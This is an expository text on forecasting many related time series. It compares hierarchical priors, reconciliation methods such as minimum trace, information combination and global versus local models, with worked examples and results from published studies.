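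Comparing a hierarchical model with separate models does not show what sharing alone adds, because a hierarchical prior does two things. It shrinks noisy coefficients towards a central value, which helps in short samples if that value is reasonable, and it uses other series to choose the value. Nugteren and colleagues compare their hierarchical prior with separate models whose coefficients have uniform priors between −1 and 1. Any gain therefore includes the benefit of shrinkage in general as well as the benefit of sharing.

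The two studies of US inflation show that the measured gain from sharing depends on the baseline. Pesaran and colleagues found that empirical Bayes lowered the squared error for 187 price categories by 11% relative to separate regressions, or about 6% in RMSE. In Müller and Watson's 17 sectors, hierarchical priors lowered the one-month RMSE by 4% relative to least squares, but fixed priors centred on zero lowered it by the same amount. Sharing probably helped Pesaran and colleagues more, because they had more series and used only 60 months of data at a time. Still, separate models with fixed priors might have achieved part of their gain without using any other series.

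## What do known sums, such as regions adding up to a country, add?

Forecasters have to estimate a hierarchical prior or a common factor from noisy data, but they know exactly how regions add up to a country. They can therefore adjust the forecasts so that the regional ones add up to the national one, which often makes the forecasts more accurate.

### From the bottom up or the top down

Suppose a country has two regions. Let $b_t$ contain the two regions' sales in week $t$, and let $y_t$ contain the country's sales followed by those of each region. The *summing matrix* $S$ links them:

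$$y_t=S\,b_t,\qquad S=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The top row of $S$ adds the two regions together, and each of the other rows copies one region. For a larger structure, $S$ has one row per series and one column per bottom-level series (one that isn't a sum of others). The same series can add up in more than one way. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Australian unemployment data with 48 bottom-level series, one for each combination of eight states and territories and six lengths of job search. These add up to eight series by state or territory, six by length of search, and one national total, so $S$ has 63 rows.

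Suppose separate models forecast next week's sales at 100 for the country, 40 for region 1 and 50 for region 2. These base forecasts aren't coherent, because the regions add up to 90. *Bottom-up* forecasting keeps the regional forecasts and replaces the national one with 90. *Top-down* forecasting keeps the national forecast of 100 and divides it among the regions, usually by their shares of past sales. If region 1 has had 45% of past sales, the regions get 45 and 55.

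Bottom-up forecasting can make forecasts of the total less accurate. In the unemployment data, adding up the 48 bottom-level forecasts gave a national RMSE 71% higher than forecasting the national series directly. In Li and colleagues' other dataset, on daily electricity generation, it was 29% higher. Noise in a small series can hide a seasonal pattern that is clear in the total, and if the separate models all miss the same pattern, their errors add up in the sum.

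Top-down forecasting has the opposite weakness, because fixed shares give every region the country's seasonal pattern. If the country's sales peak in June, a beach region whose sales peak in August still gets a forecast that peaks in June. This amounts to complete pooling of everything except size. Top-down forecasts can nevertheless be unbiased, although many papers state that they are always biased, even if the forecast of the total is not. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, give a counterexample with two series that have the same average and respond equally to a common factor. Half of an unbiased forecast for the total is then an unbiased forecast for each series.

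### Adjusting all the forecasts at once

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019) proposed what is now the standard method of reconciliation. Their *minimum trace reconciliation* uses every base forecast and changes the less accurate ones more. The idea is to treat the base forecasts $\hat y$ as noisy measurements of the future values. Let $W$ be the covariance matrix of their errors, with the error variance of each forecast on its diagonal and the covariances between errors elsewhere. The forecaster then looks for the regional values $b$ whose sums lie closest to the base forecasts, in the sense of minimising

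$$(\hat y-Sb)'\,W^{-1}(\hat y-Sb)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $S'W^{-1}(\hat y-Sb)=0$, and therefore

$$\tilde b=(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\hat y,\qquad \tilde y=S\tilde b$$

This is a weighted regression of the base forecasts on the columns of $S$. If the base forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is correct, no other linear adjustment that preserves unbiasedness has a lower error variance for any of the series. The regression therefore minimises the sum of these variances, which is the trace of the error covariance matrix and gives the method its name.

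The simplest version sets $W$ to the identity matrix, as if all base forecasts were equally accurate and their errors uncorrelated. This minimises the unweighted sum of squared adjustments. The national forecast exceeds the sum of the regional ones by 10, so it falls by 3.3 to 96.7, and the regional forecasts each rise by 3.3, to 43.3 and 53.3.

Suppose instead that the errors are uncorrelated but have variances of 4 for the country, 1 for region 1 and 5 for region 2. If the adjustments are $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the forecaster minimises

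$$\frac{a_0^2}{4}+\frac{a_1^2}{1}+\frac{a_2^2}{5}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad a_1+a_2-a_0=10$$

The solution divides the gap in proportion to the variances. The national forecast falls by 4, and the regional ones rise by 1 and 5, which gives 96, 41 and 55. With these variances, the methods compare as follows:

| | Forecasts | Error variance: country | Region 1 | Region 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
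| Base forecasts | 100, 40, 50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| Bottom-up | 90, 40, 50 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 12.00 |
| Equal weights | 96.7, 43.3, 53.3 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 2.78 | 6.67 |
| Minimum trace | 96, 41, 55 | 2.40 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 5.80 |

Equal weights reduce the sum of the variances but make the forecast for region 1 worse, because they adjust a good forecast by a large amount based on two poorer ones.

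Reconciliation can only correct errors that make forecasts at different levels disagree. Suppose an unexpected heatwave adds 10 cans to sales in each of two regions. Each regional forecast is then 10 too low and the national forecast is 20 too low, so the forecasts still add up and there is no gap to correct. Nguyen and colleagues show the same thing algebraically, by proving that minimum trace reconciliation is equivalent to regressing each series' past forecast errors on the past gaps between levels, then using the current gap to predict the next error. Unlike the sums, a common factor can help to forecast the lasting effects of a shock that hits every region.

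### Too many covariances to estimate

The forecaster has to estimate $W$ from past errors, and the number of entries in $W$ grows with the square of the number of series. The Australian tourism data used by Bertani and colleagues have 308 bottom-level series, which form 47,278 pairs. With 96 months of errors, about 2,400 of those pairs would have an estimated correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 even if none of the errors were really correlated. The formula then inverts $W$, which magnifies these estimation errors. If the errors of some forecasts happened to cancel in the past, inverting $W$ gives that combination a large weight, as if it were almost exact. With more series than observations, the estimated $W$ has no inverse.

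One remedy is to keep the variances and set all correlations to zero. A less drastic one shrinks the correlations:

$$\hat W_{\text{shrunk}}=\delta\,\mathrm{diag}(\hat W)+(1-\delta)\,\hat W$$

With $\delta=0.5$, an estimated correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.2, while the variances stay the same. This works like a hierarchical prior with its centre fixed at zero.

Zero is a poor target for shrinking error covariances if many errors have a common cause, so Li and colleagues shrink them towards the values implied by a single common factor. A factor structure also saves memory. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping (2024) point out in *Scaleable Dynamic Forecast Reconciliation* that the full covariance matrix for 100,000 series would take up 40 gigabytes before any calculation.

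Li and colleagues compared these choices using base forecasts from separate ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors. The table gives the RMSE for the total and the average over all series. The electricity data has 23 series covering a year of daily values, and the unemployment data has 63 series covering 163 months.

| | Electricity: total | All series | Unemployment: total | All series |
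|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 18.24 | 11.58 | 115.57 | 24.84 |
| Bottom-up | 23.50 | 12.12 | 197.33 | 31.56 |
| Equal weights | 18.20 | 11.39 | 127.69 | 22.95 |
| Minimum trace, no shrinkage | 18.33 | 11.16 | 139.84 | 24.14 |
| Minimum trace, shrunk towards zero correlation | 18.18 | 11.09 | 148.79 | 24.74 |
| Minimum trace, shrunk towards one factor | 18.18 | 11.08 | 130.71 | 22.60 |

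For electricity, minimum trace reconciliation lowered the average error by about 4% with any of the three covariance estimates. The choice of estimate mattered much more for unemployment. Shrinking towards zero correlation improved forecasts of the bottom-level series but raised the average error, and equal weights, which need no covariance estimate, beat both older versions of minimum trace. Shrinking towards one factor worked best, perhaps because errors in unemployment forecasts tend to have the same sign when the economy turns.

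Every reconciled forecast of national unemployment was worse than the original, and the best in the table was 10% worse. The original was therefore the better choice for anyone who needed only the national figure. Reconciliation is guaranteed to improve the forecast for every series only when $W$ is correct and the base forecasts are unbiased. Here it pulled a good national forecast towards the sum of the regional forecasts, which was much less accurate.

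*Optimal Combination Forecasts on Retail Multi-Dimensional Sales Data* (Roque, Fernandes and Silva, 2019), a small study of 128 online fashion sales series with about 110 weeks of data, also found that reconciliation using only the variances worked better than full minimum trace reconciliation, which uses the covariances too.

Another problem is that forecasters tend to estimate $W$ from one-step-ahead errors on the data they used to fit the models, then apply it at every horizon. An overfitted model has small errors on that data, so its forecasts get too much weight. Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping therefore base their weights on errors from forecasts of data not used in fitting, and let the weights change over time.

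### One combination for each bottom-level series

The sums provide several forecasts of the same quantity. In the two-region example, the direct forecast for region 1 is 40, but the other two base forecasts give $100-50=50$. The direct forecast has an error variance of 1, and the indirect one has a variance of $4+5=9$. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 that two forecasts with uncorrelated errors should be weighted in inverse proportion to their variances. The weights here are 0.9 and 0.1, so the combined forecast is 41. For region 2, the direct forecast of 50 and the indirect one of $100-40=60$ both have a variance of 5, so the combined forecast is 55. These combined forecasts are the minimum trace forecasts.

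Li and colleagues prove that this works for any aggregation structure. Suppose each of the two regions has two stores. There are then four distinct ways to forecast a store:

- its own base forecast
- the region's forecast minus the forecast for the neighbouring store
- the country's forecast minus the forecasts for the other three stores
- the country's forecast minus those for the other region and the neighbouring store

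In general, each bottom-level series has one such candidate more than there are sums in the structure. The candidates share base forecasts, so their errors are correlated. If $\Omega_i$ is the covariance matrix of those errors for series $i$, the best weights are

$$w_i=\frac{\Omega_i^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1'\,\Omega_i^{-1}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Calculating these weights for each bottom-level series separately and adding up the results gives exactly the minimum trace forecasts.

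The problem splits up in this way because the weighted regression already has the lowest possible variance for every sum of stores as well as for each store. This is surprising because the errors for two stores both affect the regional total. However, accepting a slightly worse forecast for one store so that its error offsets the other's would not reduce the variance of the total.

The result also lets forecasters deal with noisy covariances by shrinking the weights themselves. Simple averages are hard to beat when combining forecasts, so Li and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each set of weights towards equality. On the unemployment data, this lowered the average RMSE from 24.14 to 22.62 when they had not shrunk the covariances, and from 22.60 to 22.34 when they had shrunk them towards one factor. On the electricity data, the largest such reduction was from 11.16 to 11.08. Each reduction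 comes from the best of four penalised versions, so a forecaster who had to choose one in advance might gain less.

### What past data can add beyond the sums

Minimum trace reconciliation uses past data only to estimate $W$. That would be enough if each base forecast made full use of the history of every series, since nothing in the past could then predict its error. But base forecasts usually come from models that each use only one series. If sales in region 1 react to the weather a week before those in region 2, the forecast for region 1 contains information about region 2 that may not show up in the gap between the country forecast and the sum of the regional forecasts.

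Nguyen and colleagues therefore regress each series on the past base forecasts of all the series, and use the fitted equations to make new forecasts. They call this information combination. The results add up automatically. With the past base forecasts in a matrix $X$ and the actual values in a matrix $Y$, the least squares coefficients are

$$\hat B=(X'X)^{-1}X'Y$$

Each column of $Y$ is one series, and the country's column is the sum of the regions' columns. The country's coefficients are then the sum of the regions' coefficients, so its forecasts are the sum of theirs. A ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, preserves these sums as long as the penalty is the same for every series.

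Nguyen and colleagues used a simulation to separate the value of the sums from the value of the extra information. Two series follow the same persistent factor, each with its own noise, and a third series is their total. The simulation uses the true parameters throughout, so estimation error affects none of the methods. The table gives the sum of the three mean squared errors, both when every forecast uses only its own series' past and when one of the two forecasters knows the factor's next value.

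| | Own past only | One forecaster knows the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Equal weights | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| Minimum trace | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| Information combination | 8.484 | 3.952 |

When each series was forecast from its own past, minimum trace reconciliation reduced the error by only 0.4% and information combination by 1.3%. Reconciliation probably gains more on real data because it averages out mistakes in the models, which were absent from this simulation. When one forecaster had inside knowledge, minimum trace reconciliation achieved about 90% of the available improvement, because the gap between forecasts at different levels reflected much of what that forecaster knew. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a finance ministry that knows the schedule of government payments when it forecasts one component of GDP.

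They also tested the method on monthly Australian tourism from 1998 to 2019, with 77 regions that add up to 27 zones, seven states and territories, and the country. The table shows the percentage change in mean squared error compared with the base forecasts, over horizons of one to twelve months. The base forecasts come from ARIMA models or exponential smoothing.

| | ARIMA: Australia | ARIMA: zones | Smoothing: Australia | Smoothing: zones |
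|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +59.1 | +4.0 | +34.4 | +2.5 |
| Equal weights | +0.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 | −3.5 |
| Minimum trace with shrinkage | +16.1 | −7.2 | +10.4 | −3.2 |
| Information combination with a ridge penalty | −6.3 | −15.1 | −7.0 | −7.5 |

Minimum trace reconciliation again improved the lower-level forecasts but made the national forecast worse. Information combination improved both, but only when its regressions included a penalty. Each regression has 112 predictors and begins with 120 months of data. Without a penalty, the average squared error was more than four times that of the ARIMA forecasts.

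Some of this gain may not come from other series. The ridge penalty pulls each forecast towards the historical mean of its series, which alone can improve a noisy forecast. When exponential smoothing replaced ARIMA, the base forecasts for the zones had about 10% lower error, and the gain from information combination was only half as large. This suggests that some of the gain comes from correcting weak base forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues don't report results from regressing each series on only its own base forecast, which would show how much the other series contribute.

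### Shared priors inside an aggregation structure

Any set of series adds up to something, so a forecaster can't learn from the sums whether the series have similar dynamics. In the electricity data, rooftop solar, wind and coal generation all count towards one total, but solar output depends on sunlight, wind output depends on the weather, and operators can run coal plants when they choose. If generation totals 100 and solar accounts for 10, the rest must be 90, but it may have a different seasonal pattern or persistence from solar.

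In *Hierarchies Everywhere*, Hollyman and colleagues add similarity as an assumption of its own. They argue that series in the same structure often share characteristics once the forecaster has allowed for differences in size, which is the exchangeability argument of Lindley and Smith. The two meanings of "hierarchical" meet in their model, which has a hierarchical prior and also produces coherent forecasts. It works in four steps:

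1. A cautious model for the bottom-level series gives each one its own level and monthly pattern, but the same rules govern how these change in every series.
2. The model estimates how much each base forecast adds to the cautious one. A coefficient of 0.3 means that if the base forecast is one standard deviation higher, the expected outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations. A hierarchical prior pulls these coefficients towards a common value.
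3. Common factors spread the information in higher-level forecasts to the bottom-level series. For the tourism data, there is one factor for the country, one for each of seven states and one for each of four purposes of travel. A region responds only to the factors for the groups it belongs to.
4. The forecasts derived from each level are combined, with a prior that favours equal weights.

Hollyman and colleagues compared this model with minimum trace reconciliation and with an earlier method of theirs, which averages coherent forecasts from the different levels without shared priors. They scored the forecasts over one to twelve months by out-of-sample $R^2$, in per cent, where 100 is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than the series' average for that month of the year.

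| | Base forecasts | Minimum trace with shrinkage | Simple averaging | Shared priors and factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 48.3 | 48.9 | 47.5 | 50.2 |
| Australia, by purpose of travel | 33.8 | 34.8 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Regions | 5.1 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| Regions, by purpose of travel | −0.1 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

At the bottom level, separate models did no better than the seasonal averages, so there was a lot to gain from other series. The new model beat minimum trace reconciliation by 4.1 points there, but simple averaging achieved 3.1 of those. The shared priors and the factors together account for at most the remaining point, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. When the whole forecast distribution was scored, the new model did best across all series overall, but minimum trace reconciliation did better for the national total.

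The model also consistently gave low weight to the base forecasts for the bottom-level series. Hollyman and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could leave out these forecasts and rely on the shared model at that level, which would save most of the work of making base forecasts.

### Modelling only the bottom level

Bertani and colleagues prove that forecasts for the upper levels are unnecessary in principle. Every total is a sum of bottom-level series, so the correct joint distribution of those series determines the distribution of every total, and no other forecast has a better expected score. Ordinary bottom-up forecasting treats the series as independent, so its intervals for totals can be far too narrow, as in the example of the 100 stores.

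Their joint bottom-up method is a Bayesian vector autoregression of the bottom-level series that allows shocks to different series to be correlated within a month. The model draws many possible futures for all these series together and sums the series within each draw to get the totals, so every draw is coherent without reconciliation.

The difficulty is again the number of parameters. With 308 tourism series and 12 monthly lags, the model has more than 1.1 million possible coefficients, but each estimation window contains only 96 months of data. A quick filter keeps the 12 or 24 past values most strongly correlated with each series. A prior then pulls weak coefficients almost to zero while barely changing strong ones. Even then, fitting the model once took about seven hours on a laptop.

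The prior on the coefficients is centred at zero, whereas a hierarchical prior would be centred at a value estimated from the group. When a region has little data, its estimated persistence and seasonal pattern are therefore not pulled towards those of similar regions. The method shares information between series through leads and lags and through correlated shocks, so in this respect it is closer to a factor model.

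In 157 successive tests on the tourism data, the version with 24 predictors scored at least 6% better than reconciliation methods at every level, and at least 17% better than ordinary bottom-up forecasting. The score measures the quality of the whole joint distribution. The 24-predictor version typically scored about 10% better than a version with the same number of predictors but independent shocks, so much of the gain came from modelling the shocks jointly.

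Forecasts of the totals were still useful. When Bertani and colleagues fitted their model at every level and reconciled the results, the point forecasts tended to improve, although the forecast distributions tended to get worse. Reconciliation would add nothing to a perfect model of the bottom level, but a model with a million possible coefficients and 96 months of data is far from perfect, and patterns it misses in the regions can be visible in the national series.

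The second test used monthly sales of 149 hobby products at Walmart, summed over time into quarters and half-years rather than across stores or products. The joint method scored at least 2% better than the alternatives on average across months, quarters and half-years, though two reconciliation methods did slightly better for half-years. It also scored 26% better than the version with independent shocks, a larger gain than in the tourism data. Product sales were more strongly correlated than tourism, and each window had only 48 months of data, so the independent version could easily fit a shared shock as a lead or lag.

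Bertani and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose order quantities that would keep the number of products out of stock at the same time below a limit. This depends on how demand for different products moves together, which cannot be learned from sums over months. With every method, stockouts exceeded the limit more often than planned. The joint method came closest to the target, while most of the others missed it badly when the limit was only a few products.

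## Must the series be alike for one shared model to work?

Forecasters have usually reserved global models for series that resemble one another. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) gives the standard reason, which is that a single model assumes similar dynamics everywhere and may miss patterns unique to one series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that similarity is not strictly necessary, because for any finite set of series, however different, some global model makes the same forecasts as a collection of local models.

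### One function for every history

Suppose a chain fits a separate model to each of its 100 stores. A single function that takes a store's full sales history as input can always reproduce all 100 forecasts. It can look up the history in a table and return the forecast from that store's model. This works even if two stores have identical histories, because the same fitting procedure gives both the same model and therefore the same forecast.

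The argument fails for regression in general. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting sales of ice cream and umbrellas from temperature alone. On a hot day, ice cream sales are high and umbrella sales are low, so no single function of temperature can predict both. A single function can predict both if each product's own past sales are also an input.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the function or how much data that would take, and a function that only looks up old histories is useless for new ones. As Bai and Chu note, forecasters still have to choose by fitting both kinds of model and comparing them.

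The theorem also requires the function to use the whole history. A model with a four-week memory takes only the last four values as input, so it gives two stores the same forecast whenever those values match, even if only one store has a Christmas peak. A global model may therefore need a longer memory than a set of local models to match their forecasts.

### Telling two stores apart

Take the two stores from the discussion of pooling, where one keeps 80% of last week's deviation from normal sales and the other keeps 20%. The best single coefficient for both was about 0.64. Suppose each store sold 100 cans more than normal two weeks ago, and no new shocks have occurred since:

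| Store | Two weeks ago | Last week | Forecast with one shared coefficient | Forecast with two shared coefficients | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 80% | 100 | 80 | 51 | 64 | 64 |
| Keeps 20% | 100 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 4 |

The model with two coefficients uses the same formula for both stores:

$$\hat y_t=(0.8+0.2)\,y_{t-1}-(0.8\times0.2)\,y_{t-2}=y_{t-1}-0.16\,y_{t-2}$$

It works because the last two values together show how fast each store's sales return to normal.

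Real sales are noisy, and noise makes this formula less accurate. With shocks of variance 1, the formula adds 0.34 to the average squared error, while the single coefficient adds 0.14. The best linear formula with two lags adds 0.12, and allowing unlimited lags only reduces this to about 0.116.

A nonlinear function can do much better by using the earlier weeks to judge which of the two coefficients fits a store, then applying that coefficient to last week's sales. After four weeks of evidence, the typical odds in favour of the correct coefficient are about 7 to 1 for the persistent store and 2 to 1 for the other. After 20 weeks, they are about 22,000 to 1 and 40 to 1.

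This resolves the apparent conflict with Pesaran and colleagues, in whose analysis heterogeneity always adds an error to pooled forecasts. They fix a few predictors in advance and give every series the same linear coefficients. A flexible global model also uses the same parameters for every series, but its response can depend on the series' history. Heterogeneity then reduces accuracy only where it can't be inferred from the history or the model can't make use of it. A store with four weeks of sales still gets a forecast better suited to the average store than to that store. The same is true of any store if the model is linear or uses only a short history.

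### Why a complex global model need not overfit

A flexible model has more ways to overfit, but a global model has far more data to prevent it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman compare the two approaches with a bound on the average error for new data, $E_{\text{out}}$, given the error on the data used for fitting, $E_{\text{in}}$. With errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

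$$E_{\text{out}}<E_{\text{in}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(2/\delta)}{2nN}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of series, $n$ is the number of effectively independent observations in each, and $M$ is the number of possible results from fitting. If a global method chooses one of 1,000 functions for all the series, $M$ is 1,000, whereas if a local method makes that choice separately for each of 1,000 series, $M$ is $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$.

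With 100 observations per series and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.007 for the global method and 0.186 for the local one. The global method's bound would be as loose as the local one only if its set of candidate functions grew to $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$. A single neural network with thousands of parameters can therefore be a simpler description of a large dataset than thousands of small models.

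The same reasoning applies to memory, the number of lags a model uses. If each autoregressive coefficient takes up 64 bits, a model with $L$ lags has $2^{64L}$ possible versions. A set of local models with $L_i$ lags each is then as complex as one global model with $\sum_i L_i$ lags. By this count, 617 local models with three lags each match the complexity of a global model with 1,851 lags.

These bounds describe the worst case, so a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better forecast. They also assume independent series, and common shocks reduce the amount of information in a large group. The bounds concern the average over all series. For any one series, the bound favours a local model of the same type, because the global model must also fit the other series.

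### Tests on 17 collections

Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared deliberately simple global models with standard local methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, on 17 collections of series ranging from hospital patient counts to the movements of a double pendulum. They gave the global models no information about seasons.

The 617 monthly series from the M1 forecasting competition cover fields as different as demography and industry. A single linear model with 25 lags forecast them better than any of the local methods, which fit a separate model to each series. The single model has about 25 coefficients, whereas separate ARIMA models need about 1,600 in total.

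The error fell by almost 30% when the memory grew from 12 to 13 months. With 13 lags, a model can add last year's change between the same two months to last month's value. This captures any seasonal pattern and changes the forecast little for non-seasonal series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman similarly attribute the drop to the mixture of seasonal and non-seasonal series.

With enough memory, the linear model beat the local methods on nearly all the collections, although some tests included only the longer series. Extra memory made forecasts worse for car parts and for a retailer's individual products, both of which have many periods without sales. Across four of the competition datasets, local models tended to fit past data better than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, which suggests that their main weakness is overfitting.

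The hardest test combined all 100,000 series of the M4 competition, from hourly to yearly, and limited the global models to the last 12 values. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for forecasts one step ahead. MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of a naive forecast on past data.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Separate ARIMA models | 0.762 |
| Separate exponential smoothing models | 0.764 |
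| One linear model | 0.928 |
| One linear model per frequency | 0.856 |
| One neural network | 0.815 |
| One neural network per frequency | 0.763 |
| One neural network with descriptive features | 0.760 |

The single linear model's error was 22% higher than that of separate ARIMA models, so differences between series reduce accuracy when a global model has little memory and little flexibility. The neural network closed about two thirds of that gap, and adding the frequency and other features of each series closed the rest. Most of those features summarise the series' own history, so they partly make up for the short memory.

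Montero-Manso and Hyndman also split datasets into ten random groups and fitted one linear model to each group. This usually improved the forecasts where a single linear model had been too simple. Random groups are no more alike than the whole dataset, so the gain must come from the extra coefficients. A forecaster who reduces the error by grouping similar series should therefore check whether random groups would reduce it as much.

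### Grouping series by forecast error

Most clustering methods group series that look alike, for instance because they have similar trends. Two series can look different and still suit the same forecasting model, so López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023), in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, group series by how well a model predicts them:

1. Divide the series into groups at random.
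2. Fit one global model to each group.
3. Move each series to the group whose model predicts it best.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

They illustrate the method with 363 days of hourly pedestrian counts from a street in Melbourne, treating each day as a series. The days fell into two groups, mostly weekdays in one and weekends in the other. For the last five hours of the day, using two models instead of one lowered the mean absolute error from 535 to 370 pedestrians. Sorting the days by calendar would have given nearly the same groups, but many datasets have no such labels.

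Grouping series by forecast error is most useful when the series are short. In simulations with three types of series and only 20 observations per series, clustering on the coefficients of separate models recovered the true groups barely better than chance. Grouping by forecast error did much better, and improved further when there were more series of each type. With 400 observations per series, clustering on the coefficients worked about as well.

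López-Oriona and colleagues then compared linear models on competition data, again using MASE:

| | Separate models | One global model | Groups by features | Groups by forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, monthly | 1.060 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| M1, quarterly | 1.244 | 1.233 | 1.181 | 1.139 |
| M3, quarterly | 0.992 | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.761 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 2.501 | 1.190 | 1.183 | 1.177 |

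Grouping the series by forecast error lowered the error of one global model by 1 to 8%. These figures are optimistic because each is the best result on the test data among many combinations of memory length and number of groups. On the yearly and monthly tourism series, groups chosen by forecast error did worse than random ones.

Choosing groups badly can make forecasts worse than those of a single global model, a problem researchers call negative transfer. In *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026) guard against this. They fit the models on one period and use a later period to assign series to groups. If a group's own model does worse than the global model in that later period, they return the whole group to the global model. They report better forecasts on two sets of Californian traffic data.

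The safeguard is weaker than it looks because the same period determines both the groups and whether to keep them. Each series has already been assigned to whichever model happened to predict that period best, so the comparison favours the group models. Using a separate period only to decide whether to keep each group would make the comparison fairer. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) adds a penalty for each group to discourage unnecessary ones, and also allows a series to have its own model.

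### What the M5 competition left open

In 2020, a global model built from gradient-boosted trees won the M5 competition, which used the Walmart sales data described earlier. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Because all the series came from one retailer, the win was weak evidence about whether a global model works for series that are unlike one another.

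It also did not show that tree models are generally best. Montero-Manso and Hyndman note that these models do well in competitions, particularly when they have external information. In *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, a standard tree model with default settings ranked last of 47 methods across seven datasets.

That article also tests whether averaging forecasts from several groupings works better than using one grouping. It divides the series into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven, and fits a neural network to each group. Each series gets six forecasts, one per grouping, and the final forecast is their average. The table gives errors as a percentage of the average of the actual and forecast values. For M3 and M4, "one network" means one for each subject area, such as finance or industry.

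| | M3 | M4 | Household electricity, monthly | Tourism | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exponential smoothing | 14.14 | 13.53 | 26.49 | 15.07 | 52.54 |
| One network | 14.82 | 14.21 | 26.76 | 15.99 | 46.52 |
| Random groups, averaged | 14.64 | 14.04 | 25.69 | 16.49 | 47.03 |
| Similar groups, averaged | 14.14 | 13.48 | 25.64 | 16.46 | 46.99 |
| One network averaged with two local methods | 13.54 | 12.73 | 23.75 | 14.26 | 48.07 |
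| Similar groups averaged with two local methods | 13.45 | 12.57 | 23.70 | 14.35 | 48.49 |

Groups of similar series beat random groups by about 0.5 points on M3 and M4 but by almost nothing on the other three datasets. Averaging one network's forecasts with those from exponential smoothing and ARIMA helped more than grouping did on every dataset except Wikipedia, where these local forecasts were poor. Once the average included them, grouping improved it by at most 0.16 points. If local forecasts are already available, averaging them with those of one global model is therefore a better first step than searching for groups.

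The article explains the Wikipedia result by saying that the dataset is homogeneous, so grouping had nothing to correct. Montero-Manso and Hyndman, however, describe the patterns in a larger set of Wikipedia series as heterogeneous. They also argue that relatedness can be defined only for a particular model and error measure, since series that need separate linear models may all suit one neural network.

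### A learned vector for each series

A forecaster can also keep one network for all series and add a few parameters for each. These parameters form an *embedding*, a short vector $e_i$ that the network takes as input along with the series' recent values:

$$\hat y_{i,t+1}=F(y_{i,t},\,y_{i,t-1},\dots,\,e_i;\ \theta)$$

Training adjusts the shared parameters $\theta$ and all the embedding vectors together. An embedding acts much like the loadings in a factor model, because it determines how one series responds to shared patterns. Unlike a loading, it can do more than scale a pattern if the network is nonlinear, but in a linear network it would only raise or lower the forecast by a constant.

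Embeddings can bring back the overfitting that a global model avoids. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a linear model in which an indicator for each series interacts with every input is equivalent to a set of separate local models. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2024), in *On the Regularization of Learnable Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting*, warn that a network can use an embedding merely to identify a series and memorise it, instead of learning what the series have in common.

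They compare several remedies. One penalises large embeddings, which is equivalent to the zero-centred prior on loadings in ordinary matrix factorisation. Another treats each embedding as a draw from a normal distribution and pulls that distribution towards a standard normal. Others disturb the embeddings during training, by setting random entries to zero or resetting all the vectors every few rounds, so the network can't rely on them too heavily.

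Disturbing the embeddings was consistently among the best remedies for overfitting. In an example with traffic data, adding embeddings improved the forecasts but made overfitting more likely. Setting random entries to zero only in the embeddings prevented the overfitting, while doing the same to the whole network made the forecasts worse. Butera and colleagues also note that a new series has no embedding until the forecaster fits one, so embeddings alone don't solve the cold-start problem.

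### Load at individual grid nodes

A model can share some components across series and keep others separate. For a varied set of investment series, *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026) estimates persistence from all the series, then fits separate models to what remains in certain blocks. In every test period, this gave better forecasts than fitting one global model to the remainder. But estimating persistence separately for each block made the forecasts worse in nine of ten periods.

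Triebe, Passow and colleagues make a similar division for electricity in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025). They forecast the next day's hourly load at more than 100 nodes of one US utility's network, with average loads from 0.16 to 37 megawatts. In their model, each node has its own trend and seasonal pattern, while all nodes share the same response to recent load and temperature.

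The study compared one model for all nodes with three models for groups of nodes with similar features, such as trend and seasonal strength. It also tested top-down forecasting based on past shares. The table gives results for the first nine months of 2021. The scaled squared error is relative to a forecast that repeats the load from 48 hours earlier.

| | Total: RMSE | Nodes: RMSE | Nodes: scaled squared error |
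|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 18.68 | 7.88 | 4.04 |
| One model for all nodes | 18.70 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Three models for groups of nodes | 17.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Grouping lowered the RMSE for the total by 5% but raised the scaled squared error for individual nodes by 10%. Triebe and colleagues suggest that each group model overfits more because it has fewer series to learn from. Errors from different models are also less alike, so they cancel out more in the total.

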